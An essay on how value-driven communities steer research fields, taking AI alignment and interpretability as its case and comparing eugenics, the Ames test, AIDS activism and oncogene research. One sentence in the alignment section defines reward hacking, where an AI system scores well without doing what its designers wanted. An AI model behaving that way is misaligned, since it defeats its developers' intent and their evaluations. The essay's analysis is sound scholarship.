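# How a values-driven community steers a young research field: AI alignment and the case of interpretability

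## What it means for a movement to steer a research field

Scientists choose problems for many reasons, such as curiosity, a supervisor's interests or an available grant, and some choose them to bring about a particular outcome in the world. A values-driven community is a group of such people who share a moral aim and try to direct research towards it. AIDS activists did this in medicine in the 1980s and 1990s. Since about 2000, people who fear serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have done the same in AI research. Their field is AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. One approach within it, interpretability, is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and why the model produces its outputs. Interpretability drew much enthusiasm, and in December 2025 and December 2026 the largest interpretability teams announced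 changes of direction.

Suppose several hundred people take up interpretability because they think it could help prevent a catastrophe. Does the field then work on better problems than it otherwise would? Does knowing their motive make established scientists trust the results more, or less? And if interpretability turns out to be a poor way of preventing the catastrophe, do these people find out sooner because they care about the outcome, or later because they have built their careers around it?

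### Problem selection, credibility and error correction

Problem selection is the choice of which questions researchers in a field work on, and in what proportions. A community has changed it if people, papers or money shifted towards the community's questions beyond what the field was already doing. Growth alone is weak evidence of this, since a movement can attach itself to work that was about to grow anyway. The case is stronger if researchers say they changed topic for the movement's reasons, or if the movement paid for work that no other funder wanted. Even then, the change is an improvement only if the neglected question was worth answering.

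Credibility is how far scientists outside the community accept its people, methods and results. They can accept some of these without the others, and a reviewer may accept a paper and still think its author's motive silly. The best evidence of credibility is what outsiders do, such as publishing the work in venues they control, hiring the people who did it, or building on the methods in their own research. Their public statements about the movement are weaker evidence.

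Error correction means noticing that a result or a priority is mistaken and then moving people and money accordingly. Evidence for it includes how long the move took, who found the mistake, and whether anyone was in a position to find it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break the central claim, and found none. The sample is tiny (the 95% confidence interval runs up to 27.8%), Navaie did the coding alone, and a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself. The pilot also did not include mainstream papers, which might have done no better. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations in some substance, so these researchers readily admit in print that they could be wrong, but it is less clear whether anyone else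 checks their work.

### Frickel and Gross's theory of movements in science

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross drew on the study of political protest to explain how groups like this arise and why some new schools of thought win followers, prestige and a lasting place in science. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to advance a research programme against resistance from other scientists or intellectuals. The resistance is essential, since people whose new idea meets no opposition don't need a movement. Members consciously share a programme, and they want to change who gets attention and resources in their field. Every movement eventually fades away or settles into something stable, like a subfield or a discipline.

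One recent case illustrates all four of Frickel and Gross's propositions about when movements emerge and succeed. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age* (Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller, 2025) studies the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, a campaign by biologists and philosophers who think standard evolutionary theory gives too large a role to genes and too small a role to organisms and their environments.

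The first proposition is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in a field have complaints about its central tendencies. Dissent is risky, but less so for people with secure posts. All 14 supporters whom Veigl and her co-authors formally interviewed were tenured professors. Newcomers can also bring grievances. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a blog essay on the theory, gives the example of women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the prevailing wisdom did not fit their experience.

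A movement is also more likely to succeed if it can get money, jobs, prestige and places to publish. Around 2016, the evolutionary dissenters won a $7.5 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation, a private funder interested in the relationship between science and religion, and the money let them run a coordinated research programme.

The third proposition is that movements grow where members have sustained contact with potential recruits, such as in laboratories, departments, conferences and research retreats. Many of the campaign's central figures met in Altenberg, Austria, in 2008, and in 2016 the Royal Society and the British Academy held a joint meeting on their ideas.

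Finally, members have to frame their ideas so that they address the concerns of people already in the field. The dissenters claimed the developmental biologist Conrad Waddington as a forerunner and said his contemporaries had dismissed his work. They also published their 2010 volume as a companion to a new edition of Julian Huxley's book on the Modern Synthesis, the theory they wanted to revise.

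The Templeton grant also shows how one of these conditions can work against another, because it paid for research but reduced trust in the movement. The foundation had earlier supported researchers who later became prominent advocates of Intelligent Design, the claim that evolution needed a designer. Critics accused the dissenters of taking funds from a dubious source, and opponents of the 2016 meeting reportedly compared it to giving homeopaths a platform. It is hard to say how much of the hostility the money caused, because the theory itself was already controversial, and Veigl and colleagues set out to study the dissenters more than their opponents.

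Understanding Society objects that Frickel and Gross offer some useful generalisations about favourable conditions but not a general theory, because they say little about how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. A bigger limitation here is that their propositions are about whether a movement succeeds, and a movement can succeed while being wrong. Frickel accepts that success doesn't depend on merit alone. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), an interview for an AI safety institute, he called new ideas "necessary but insufficient" and said that winning ideas are those whose champions organise support for them. The theory is also meant to cover bandwagons, the sociologist Joan Fujimura's term for many researchers moving to one approach in a short time. So a community that meets all four conditions has shown that it can steer a field,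 though it may be steering it in a useless direction.

### Undone science

The best argument for letting a movement steer a research field comes from what sociologists call undone science, research that a social group wants but that nobody funds or carries out. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues developed the idea with David Hess in *Undone Science* (2010), building on his earlier work. Research is expensive, and the people who set the agendas of public and private funders tend to follow their own assumptions and interests. Some questions then go unasked even though many people would benefit from the answers, and a group with different interests is well placed to notice them.

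One of their cases concerns air pollution near oil refineries and chemical plants. Regulators usually sampled for 24 hours every sixth day to get a broad picture of air quality, and Louisiana's legal limits were eight-hour or annual averages. People living next to the plants worried about the short bursts of pollution when a plant burned off gas or had an accident. In 1994 a California engineering firm designed a cheap sampler, known as the bucket, that captures a few minutes of air. Activists had the samples analysed by the same federal method that regulators use, which made the measurements hard to dismiss as amateur work. With buckets, residents of Norco, Louisiana, found very high concentrations of toxic compounds, and in 2002 Shell Chemical began its own extensive monitoring programme there.

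That is a real but incomplete change in problem selection. Shell's programme also looked at long-term averages, so it did not show how the bursts might affect people's health. The activists hurt their own case when they compared a sample of a few minutes with a legal limit meant for much longer periods and announced that benzene was at 29 times that limit. Experts rejected such comparisons, and they were right on that narrow point. The residents had gained a hearing by using the established method, but overstating the result gave officials a reason to stop listening to them.

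Movements can also prevent research. Frickel and colleagues draw on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities, many of whom avoided certain topics for fear of activists. One refused to work with primates. Alcohol researchers said that trials teaching alcoholics to drink in moderation were taboo because Alcoholics Anonymous had so successfully defined treatment as lifelong abstinence. Some movements with strong moral commitment do not try to steer research at all. At a leading British breast cancer charity, most of the supporters interviewed raised money and thought it wrong to tell scientists what to study. Possible environmental causes of the disease remained a marginal topic through some thirty years of growing activism.

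The concept explains how a movement can improve a field's choice of problems, but a movement may not do so. Scientists may have passed over a question because they thought it was dull or unanswerable, and sometimes they were right. Hess's review *Undone science and social movements* points out that new fields draw funding away from old ones, which changes what remains unknown. A movement that fills one gap may therefore open another that it has no particular reason to notice.

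### Where values may enter

One common ideal of science is that moral and political values should have no part in research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* discusses this value-free ideal as one of the main ways of understanding objectivity. The ideal still allows values to influence the choice of problem. Max Weber, who gave an early version of it in 1904, thought values were bound to guide which questions social scientists ask. Some philosophers allow values a larger role. Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, notes that nobody objects to values like accuracy and honesty, which good science needs; the dispute is over social values. More broadly, she argues that social values get into scientific reasoning, often as unnoticed assumptions, and that the remedy is criticism from people who hold different values. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the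 Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that for research that informs public policy, the value-free ideal would be a bad one even if scientists could reach it.

Douglas still distinguishes between direct and indirect roles for values. A value plays a direct role when it is itself the reason for a choice, as when a toxicologist studies a pesticide because she cares about farm workers. Douglas accepts this when the toxicologist chooses her problem but not when she decides what her results show, because wanting the pesticide to be harmful is no evidence that it is. A value plays an indirect role when it affects how much evidence is enough, given that clearing a dangerous chemical and banning a safe one have different consequences. Douglas accepts that role throughout research. Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, replies that the distinction can mean several different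 things and is difficult to use for policing what scientists do. An observer may be unable to tell a researcher who asks for less evidence because the stakes are high from one who believes what she hopes. In alignment, high stakes are a good reason to demand very strong evidence before calling an AI system safe, as Navaie does. They can also seem a good reason to back a promising line of research on slight evidence. This may be a sensible bet, but high stakes are not evidence that the research will work.

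### The communities around AI alignment

Alignment is part of AI safety, the wider field that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Much of its early thinking came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a sufficiently capable AI could threaten humanity's survival. Neither worked in machine learning, so alignment does not fit well with Frickel and Gross's first proposition, about high-status insiders with complaints. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says AI safety took shape as a field in the mid-2010s. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives much of the credit to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned Bostrom and Yudkowsky's worry into five technical problems. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

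Interpretability exists because developers train AI models instead of writing their rules by hand. A trained model is an enormous collection of numbers, and even its developers cannot simply read them to find out why it gave a certain answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations into parts people can understand. Many people who work on interpretability have no particular interest in catastrophic risks from AI.

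Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Many of its members came to see reducing the risk of human extinction as a moral priority, and the movement was an early funder of AI safety. The rationalist forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, are websites where people interested in careful reasoning and AI risk post essays and research. Readers comment and vote on the posts, which appear without formal peer review.

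Mainstream machine learning consists of the researchers who publish mainly at large peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They judge progress largely by shared public benchmarks, and the conferences encourage authors to release their code. The groups overlap a good deal. The same person may post a result on a forum and later publish it at NeurIPS.

Critics tend to see the AI safety community as closed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes it as dynamic but insular, with its own vocabulary and overlapping funders, and says it grew up mainly outside universities. The account is hostile and also ties the community's ideas to eugenics, but one can accept its description of the institutions without accepting that link. *Studying People to Study AI* reports a milder complaint, that the field's links to effective altruism and rationalism made its members think alike and kept other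 voices out. It adds that the field has since broadened. If Longino is right about criticism, this complaint bears directly on error correction, because people who share an aim may also share the assumptions that need checking.

### The missing comparison

If a large share of alignment researchers moved into interpretability over three years, they might have weighed the alternatives and chosen well, or they might have followed their friends, their funders and a run of exciting results. Either way, there would be more papers, recruits and grants. To tell the two apart, it would help to see where equally able people went in a second alignment field that had the same problem but no movement behind it, but no such field exists. Frickel had a similar worry about his own subject. He told Muehlhauser that single case studies reveal little about the broader forces at work and that he wanted to see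 explicitly comparative research.

If researchers who never cared about catastrophe took up the same methods at the same time, the shared moral aim probably explains little of the growth. If people wrote down in advance what would change their minds, and later did change them, that is evidence of good judgement. Joining before there were results and staying after the results were poor suggests enthusiasm instead. Even this is not conclusive, since a project with a small chance of a very large benefit will usually fail and may still have been worth trying. Leaving is also hard to interpret, because a team that drops an approach may have recognised a mistake or may have found something newer to be excited about.

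## Three movements that changed biology and medicine, 1904–1996

Old movements are easier to judge than current ones because historians know how the research turned out. In the twentieth century, eugenicists, geneticists who were worried about chemicals, and AIDS activists each changed what biologists or doctors studied. Each group also relied for a time on evidence weaker than it looked.

### Eugenics and the study of human heredity

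Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by influencing who had children. Most of them believed that intelligence, criminality, poverty and mental illness were largely hereditary, and that people with bad traits were having more children than people with good ones. Some critics say that AI safety descends from this movement, but the history of eugenics is instructive whether or not they are right.

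The movement's scientific leader in the United States was Charles Davenport, a biologist who had taught at Harvard and Chicago and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. In 1904 the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation, began funding his Station for Experimental Evolution at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. In 1910 Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow, paid for a Eugenics Record Office alongside it. She later gave the office to the Carnegie Institution with a $500,000 endowment, according to *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, an internal history held by the DNA Learning Center (DNALC). Davenport therefore had the prestige, money and institutional base that Frickel and Gross think a scientific movement needs.

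The office mainly used pedigrees, family trees marked with each member's traits. Fieldworkers visited families, questioned relatives and neighbours, and noted who drank, stole or seemed "feebleminded", a loose label for low intelligence. Davenport thought a single recessive gene caused feeblemindedness. On that theory, a child would be affected only if both parents passed on the gene, and each child of two healthy carriers would have about a one in four chance of being affected.

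*Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) describes how researchers fitted families to this theory. If two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, the researchers assumed that both were carriers and searched the family's history for other feebleminded members. They often read the trait into whatever descriptions they could find, so almost any family could be made to fit. The descriptions were also poor. In 1916, one fieldworker wrote about William Dack, a Pennsylvania man who had been dead for almost fifty years. She relied on a few old settlers who remembered him as silly, a drinker and a thief.

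The main problem, which better records would not have solved, is that families share a home as well as genes. If drunkenness or poverty recurs over three generations, children may have inherited a tendency to it, or they may have grown up in conditions that would have damaged anyone. Both explanations predict the same family tree, so collecting more trees wouldn't show which is right. A researcher would need cases such as children adopted at birth, who get their genes from one family and their upbringing from another. In 1916 Davenport even published pedigrees for the inheritance of pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of the vitamin niacin, which ran in families because relatives ate the same poor diet.

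The earliest serious attack Allen describes came from other eugenicists. In 1913 David Heron, of Karl Pearson's Galton Laboratory in London, reviewed the American studies of feeblemindedness and found them careless and contradictory. The text did not match the tables, carriers were described as normal in one place and intermediate in another, and the figures did not support the stated ratios. Heron had high hopes for eugenics and feared that such work would put it outside "the pale of true science". Pearson's group also distrusted Mendelian genetics, which Davenport relied on, and this may have made the criticism easier for Americans to dismiss.

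American geneticists were slower to speak up. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who became famous for his work on fruit flies, resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association in 1915 because he thought it was claiming more than it could justify, but he did so in a private letter to Davenport. Others also expressed their doubts only in letters. Morgan made the argument about upbringing in print in 1925, when he wrote that the misfortunes of supposedly degenerate families might be "communicated rather than inherited". Allen thinks the earlier silence left the public believing that geneticists as a whole endorsed eugenics.

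Meanwhile, the eugenicist Harry Laughlin, who ran the Record Office under Davenport, surveyed American prisons in 1921 and told Congress that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had a greater inborn tendency to crime. For each nationality, he divided its share of prisoners by its share of the population, so a score above 1.0 meant that the group was overrepresented in prison. In 1924 Joseph Gilman, a professor of business administration, identified several errors in the calculation. Laughlin had not corrected for sex or age, although prisons held twelve times as many men as women and immigrants were more often men. He had compared prisoners in 1921 with the population in 1910, before large numbers of immigrants had arrived. Prisons in the north-east, where immigrants were concentrated, had also answered his questionnaire more often than prisons elsewhere. All of these errors made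 immigrants look more criminal. Laughlin had noticed the mismatch of dates and defended it, arguing that newcomers take some time to end up in prison.

Congress passed strict immigration quotas that year anyway, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state forcibly sterilise inmates of institutions. Much of the public criticism from geneticists came after these decisions.

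Only the funders could stop the work. In 1923 John Merriam, the president of the Carnegie Institution, asked Morgan and other geneticists about the research at Cold Spring Harbor. They told him that most of it was second or third rate, but he kept funding it. In 1930 he sent a committee that included the geneticist L. C. Dunn, and it criticised the office's reliance on fieldworkers' subjective judgements. A second committee, which Allen dates to 1935 in one place and 1937 in another, found that hardly anyone had used the records and called the indexing system futile. Davenport had retired in 1934, and Laughlin's health was failing. In July 1939, according to the DNALC notes, the office became the Genetics Record Office. Its funding ended on 31 December that year.

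The closure came twenty-six years after Heron's critique and sixteen years after Merriam's first enquiry. It is uncertain how much the criticism mattered. Allen suspects that it influenced the foundations most, but the Depression had also reduced funding and shown that outside events could quickly ruin even people with good genes. Leading eugenicists almost never changed their minds, but the psychologist Carl Brigham did. He had found that recent immigrants did worse on army intelligence tests than those who had lived in America longer, and concluded that the quality of immigrants was falling. The journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the scores followed years of schooling much more closely. Brigham later withdrew his claims. Some American school textbooks still taught eugenic ideas in the 1950s.

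So the movement did change which problems scientists chose to study, but in America it mostly produced an archive that nobody needed. The eugenicists were right that human heredity was a neglected scientific problem worth studying, and Pearson's journal, the *Annals of Eugenics*, became the *Annals of Human Genetics*. But they were so sure of the answer that they chose a method that could not have proved them wrong.

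### Genetic toxicology and the Ames test

In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson discovered, during wartime work on mustard gas, that chemicals can cause mutations. For the next two decades geneticists used such chemicals, known as mutagens, mainly as tools for studying genes. In the late 1960s a few geneticists began to worry that pesticides, food additives, drugs and cosmetics might be causing mutations in people's sex cells, which their descendants could inherit for generations. The usual toxicity tests would not have detected these mutations. This was a fairly pure case of undone science, except that scientists themselves noticed the gap.

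*Chemical Consequences* (Frickel, 2004) describes how they organised. They founded the Environmental Mutagen Society in early 1969, with a charter that linked the study of mutagens to public health. It had 87 members that June and 452 a year later. Its president, Alexander Hollaender, had directed the Biology Division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, then the centre of American research on mutation. Several members belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, and committees of the academy's research council helped run conferences and training workshops. Three members testified at a Senate hearing on chemicals in 1971. The society also brought in scientists from industry, who might otherwise have led the opposition.

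Before 1969, individual scientists who raised the issue had met indifference and sometimes resistance from colleagues, foundations and companies. By 1976 there were eight more societies like the American one and four new journals. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences had its own branch for research on mutagens, and Congress had passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which made mutation a concern in the testing of new chemicals. The movement was not the only cause of these changes. The federal government was already expanding environmental research, and Frickel says that the new agencies and programmes gave the scientists new opportunities. But most geneticists in 1966, even those in government laboratories, were committed to basic research, and a good number of them changed direction within a few years. The case fits Frickel and Gross's propositions very well, but it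 is hardly an independent test of them, because Frickel published it a year before the general theory.

The field needed to check thousands of chemicals, but testing one for cancer in rodents took two years or more and cost around $150,000. Bruce Ames, a biochemist at Berkeley, developed a bacterial test that took about two days, and by the mid-1970s commercial laboratories charged about $200 for it.

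The Ames test works like this:

1. The researcher takes a strain of *Salmonella* bacteria with a defective gene, so that the bacteria cannot make histidine, a nutrient they need to grow.
2. She mixes the bacteria with the chemical and an extract of rat liver in a thin layer of warm agar, and pours it onto a plate that contains very little histidine.
3. She leaves the plate in an incubator. Almost all the bacteria stop growing, but any bacterium in which a new mutation has repaired the defect can make its own histidine and grow into a visible colony.
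4. She counts the colonies and compares them with a plate that received no chemical, since a few such mutations happen by themselves. If there are clearly more colonies on the treated plate, the chemical is a mutagen.

The liver extract was important because many substances are harmless to DNA until the body converts them into other chemicals, and much of that conversion happens in the liver. *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay* (Claxton, Umbuzeiro and DeMarini, 2010) explains that earlier bacterial tests had missed most known carcinogens, or cancer-causing chemicals, for this reason. Heinrich Malling was the first to combine liver extract with the *Salmonella* strains, and Ames's group then turned the combination into a convenient plate test. Ames also made the bacteria more sensitive by weakening their DNA repair and making their cell walls easier to penetrate. He didn't patent the strains,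 and mailed them to anyone who asked. By the late 1970s more than 2,000 laboratories had requested them.

The test soon became better known for identifying likely causes of cancer than for detecting inherited damage. Many scientists thought that cancer began with mutations, so a chemical that mutated bacteria might well cause tumours in people. Joyce McCann, Ames and their colleagues tested about 300 chemicals in *Detection of carcinogens as mutagens in the Salmonella/microsome test* (1975). Of 174 carcinogens, 156 (90%) were mutagens, while few of the chemicals believed not to cause cancer were. In 1977 the US government banned children's clothing treated with the flame retardant Tris, after Ames's laboratory had found that it was a mutagen and early animal results had suggested that it caused cancer.

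Twelve years later the test looked much less impressive. In *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (1987), Raymond Tennant and his colleagues compared four short-term tests, including Ames's, with new rodent results for 73 chemicals. Each test agreed with the rodent results for only about 60% of the chemicals. Calling every chemical a carcinogen would have done as well, because 44 of the 73 caused cancer in the rodents.

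Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 90% is the test's sensitivity, the share of carcinogens it detects. The 60% is its concordance, the share of all the chemicals, carcinogenic or not, on which the bacteria and the rodents agree. A test can have high sensitivity and low concordance if it gives many false alarms. *Statistical analysis of Salmonella test data* (McCann, Gold and colleagues, 1988) found this pattern when it compared Ames results with rodent results for 48 chemicals from government testing programmes.

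| Comparison | Carcinogens that tested positive | Non-carcinogens that tested negative | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975, about 300 chemicals | 156 of 174 (90%) | Most | Not calculated |
| 1987, 73 chemicals | 20 of 44 (45%) | 25 of 29 (86%) | 45 of 73 (62%) |
| 1988, 48 chemicals, 20 versions of the test | 21 of 23 (91%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | 30 of 48 (63%) |
| 1988, the same 48 chemicals, one version | 20 of 23 (87%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 36 of 48 (75%) |

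The change of measure is part of the explanation, but the sensitivity itself was only 45% in the 1987 comparison. Tennant, Spalding and colleagues (1987) stressed the same weakness in a companion paper, *Comparative evaluation of genetic toxicity patterns of carcinogens and noncarcinogens*.

The choice of chemicals probably explains most of the fall. The carcinogens known in the early 1970s came largely from a few families, such as nitrosamines and aromatic amines, that damage DNA directly or after conversion in the liver. The government's later rodent studies covered a wider range, and some chemicals caused tumours without causing mutations. Claxton and colleagues note that the test predicts rodent cancer very well for aromatic amines but less well for chlorinated compounds, a group that includes several pesticides. The 90% figure fairly described the chemicals that scientists had examined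 by 1975, but they had no good reason to expect the same figure for the rest.

The rule for calling a result positive also matters. McCann and colleagues counted any statistically significant increase in colonies as positive, after correcting for the number of versions of the test. Another group, analysing 47 of the same 48 chemicals, generally required the number of colonies to at least double. Under that stricter rule, sensitivity fell from 91% to 77%, while the share of non-carcinogens that correctly tested negative rose from 36% to 56%. That drop in sensitivity is sizeable but too small to account for a sensitivity of 45%.

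Finally, the rodent tests may have been misleading. Researchers gave the animals nearly the highest dose they could tolerate, and about half of all chemicals tested this way caused tumours. Ames came to believe that many did so only because high doses killed cells and forced the survivors to divide, which makes mutations more likely. If so, some of the carcinogens that the *Salmonella* test seemed to miss pose little danger at ordinary doses. Nobody could settle this by experimenting on people. Estimates of the test's sensitivity still vary with the chemicals tested. *Mutagenicity of carcinogenic heterocyclic amines in Salmonella typhimurium YG strains*, a much later review, reports that *Salmonella* tests detect 70–90% of carcinogens.

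The way scientists found the problem is encouraging. Government laboratories ran the bacterial tests and the rodent studies on the same new chemicals, so nobody could choose chemicals to suit the result. The Environmental Protection Agency also recruited 196 scientists to read the published work on 23 of the field's tests, and they eventually settled on a small set for routine use. Tennant and his colleagues found that no combination of the four tests did much better than the Ames test alone, because the tests tended to make the same mistakes. Many in the field had hoped that a battery would improve on a single test.

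Regulators kept the test but expected less of it. A positive result was still a good reason for concern, since 20 of the 24 chemicals that tested positive in the 1987 data caused cancer in rodents. But so did 24 of the 49 that tested negative, so a negative result gave almost no reassurance. The test was useful, but the movement had been too optimistic about how much of the problem it covered.

### AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

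The geneticists could write to senators as respected scientists, but AIDS activists in the 1980s were mostly patients, their friends and their lovers, and few had any scientific training. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein studied how they came to influence medical research.

In September 1986, American researchers stopped a trial of AZT, the first drug to show a benefit against AIDS, because 19 of the 137 patients on a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on the drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT the following March. That month, activists in New York founded ACT UP, a protest group that demanded faster approval of drugs and wider access to experimental ones. In October 1988, more than a thousand people demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters.

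Protest won the activists attention, but Epstein argues that they needed credibility to change the trials. Some taught themselves enough virology, immunology and statistics to argue with researchers in scientific terms. They could also speak for the people the trials needed as participants. This gave them bargaining power, because patients who thought a trial unfair could ruin it. Some participants in early trials had their capsules analysed to see if they were on placebo, shared pills with one another, or secretly took other drugs.

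The activists' most effective move was to combine ethical objections with scientific ones. Many trials barred participants from taking other medicines, even to prevent deadly infections, and excluded people with abnormal blood tests. Activists said these rules were cruel and also gave misleading results, since real patients take several drugs and have abnormal blood tests. Medical statisticians were already divided on this question between those who wanted "fastidious" trials, with similar patients and tight controls, and those who wanted "pragmatic" trials that resembled ordinary practice. The activists joined the pragmatic side and found allies there. Susan Ellenberg, a government statistician, read ACT UP's critique of the trials at a 1989 conference in Montreal and agreed with much of it.

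Several changes followed. A scheme called parallel track let patients who could not join a trial get an experimental drug while the trial was still running. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, endorsed it in 1989, and the drug ddI became available this way that autumn. Community doctors began to run trials alongside the universities, and the FDA approved a treatment to prevent pneumonia based on their data. Researchers relaxed the rules about who could take part in trials. From 1990, activists also sat on the committees that planned the government's trials, although some of the scientists had strongly resisted this.

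The activists also wanted quicker answers. Trials that waited for enough people to die or fall seriously ill were slow and hard for patients to accept. One alternative was to count CD4 cells, immune cells that HIV destroys. If a drug raised the count, the FDA could approve it before anyone knew whether it lengthened life. The agency approved ddI in 1991 largely on this kind of evidence and made accelerated approval a formal policy in 1992.

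By then many doctors were giving AZT to people with HIV who still felt well. They relied mainly on an American trial that had ended early, in August 1989, after participants had taken the drug for about a year on average. Among those without symptoms, 33 of 428 on placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 of 453 on the lower dose of AZT. The trial was too short to show whether starting early would keep people alive longer, though it was reasonable to hope so.

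Concorde, a British and French trial, ran for longer. It assigned 1,749 people without symptoms either to start AZT at once or to wait until they became ill or their CD4 counts fell. Its researchers published preliminary results in April 1993. After three years, 92% of those who had started at once were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited. In each group, 18% had developed AIDS or died. Those who started early had higher CD4 counts but no lasting benefit to their health.

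Concorde undermined two things that many activists had supported, early treatment with AZT and approval based on CD4 counts. It did not overturn the 1986 trial, which had found that AZT had a large short-term benefit in people who were already very ill. Concorde's results led some activists who had once demanded faster approval to ask the FDA to slow down. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP two years before, asked the agency not to rush the approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs. The group wanted a much larger trial, with as many as 18,000 people, that would measure illness and death.

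Other activists were furious. They thought dying patients had a right to take a chance on a promising drug, and that such a trial would take years. Saquinavir won accelerated approval in December 1995. Early in 1996, though, a trial in about a thousand very ill patients showed within months that a related drug, ritonavir, reduced deaths. So the Treatment Action Group had been right that drug companies could measure survival before approval, but the trial could be far smaller than it had proposed because the drug was powerful and the patients were very ill.

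Epstein also describes a drawback of the activists' success. The few who had mastered the science, mostly educated white men, spent more and more time with researchers and less with the people they represented. Women and people of colour in the movement complained that these experts neglected their priorities. The 1992 split was partly about this conflict.

### Disease advocacy and research money

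ACT UP's success encouraged patients with other diseases to organise. A single famous case can't show whether such groups usually affect research funding. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), Rachel Kahn Best compared 53 diseases over 19 years to see whether federal research funding for a disease rose after its advocates lobbied more. On average, each additional $1,000 spent on lobbying was associated with about $25,000 more in research funding the following year.

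That is a very large return if the lobbying caused it. Following each disease over time helps, because breast cancer and a rare liver disease, for example, differ in many ways unrelated to lobbying. But it doesn't rule out other explanations. A scientific advance might lead advocates to lobby harder and Congress to spend more at about the same time. The study is also about money, and more money for a disease doesn't mean researchers chose better questions about it.

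Best found that advocacy changed how research funding was allocated, as well as which diseases received it. As more groups competed, politicians increasingly saw patients as the beneficiaries of research funding and began to compare diseases by dollars spent per death. Advocates for neglected diseases could use this comparison to argue for a larger share. The changes also favoured patients who seemed deserving, so diseases that the public blames on the sufferer, such as lung cancer, tended to do worse.

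### Why some mistakes lasted longer than others

All three movements depended on a substitute for what they wanted to know. Eugenicists used pedigrees to study inheritance, toxicologists used bacteria to predict cancer, and AIDS researchers and activists used CD4 counts to predict survival. These choices were defensible at the start, since direct evidence was slow, expensive or impossible to get. Problems arose when people relied on the substitute before anyone had properly checked it against the real outcome.

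Correction took about twenty-six years for the Record Office, twelve for the 90% figure and less than four for early AZT. These intervals depend on where one starts counting, and three cases chosen because they are well known can't establish a general rule. Still, the order makes sense given how directly each claim could be tested. The Concorde trial could compare illness and death between its groups directly. Toxicologists could compare results in bacteria with results in rodents, but not in people. Davenport's critics had strong arguments but no comparable experiment that would have forced him to concede, and he controlled the office that produced the data. The decisive checks came from a foundation, government laboratories and a European trial rather than from the movements' leaders, and each had funding that didn't require the movement's approval.

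Both sides of these disputes were morally committed. Heron attacked bad eugenics because he believed in eugenics, and the Treatment Action Group asked for slower trials because its members wanted drugs that worked. The two movements differ more clearly in who was harmed by their mistakes. Many AIDS activists had HIV and were taking the drugs, so a useless treatment harmed them and their friends. Eugenicists' mistakes harmed immigrants and people in institutions, who had almost no say in what Davenport studied.

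## Cancer genes and nanotechnology, 1976–2005

Scientists can also crowd into a new line of research without a movement pushing them. In the early 1980s many American cancer researchers began to study oncogenes, genes that help turn a normal cell into a cancerous one. They hoped to help cure cancer, but so did colleagues who had spent decades studying hormones, chemicals and the immune system. To find out why so many researchers moved at the same time, Joan Fujimura interviewed scientists, research administrators and company managers and observed laboratory work for *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988).

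### Oncogenes and doable problems

The idea came partly from research on viruses that cause tumours in animals. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues reported that the cancer-causing gene of one chicken virus had a close relative in the DNA of healthy birds. Robert Weinberg and other molecular biologists found similar genes by moving DNA from human tumours into cultured cells and looking for the pieces that made those cells cancerous. By 1983 the two groups were presenting a single theory that normal cells contain genes that can turn into cancer genes, and that this might explain tumours researchers had blamed separately on viruses, chemicals and radiation.

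Fujimura argues that the theory spread because it came in a package with standard techniques for cutting, joining, copying and reading DNA. A newcomer could use the theory to choose a gene and interpret the result, and laboratory manuals to do the experiment. In 1973 only a few specialists could join the DNA of two species. By 1982 a beginner could follow recipes in a manual and order the enzymes by post. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent one method of reading DNA, described a student with no experience of it who worked out about 1,000 letters in seven months. By 1986 machines were doing work that had once been enough for a thesis. Oncogene researchers also shared their probes, pieces of DNA that pick out a particular gene, much as Ames had shared his bacteria. One laboratory employed a technician full-time to make and post them until it handed the stocks to a national collection.

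This made many problems "doable", Fujimura's term for problems that a laboratory can study with skills and equipment it has or can easily get, and whose answers will satisfy the people who fund, publish and hire. A researcher who suspected that a certain protein made cells cancerous could identify the protein, then clone and sequence its gene. One such researcher admitted that sequencing "may not solve the cancer problem, but it will give some information". Established scientists could join without abandoning what they knew. One who studied how radiation makes cells cancerous sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn the techniques, so they could test whether radiation worked by altering these genes.

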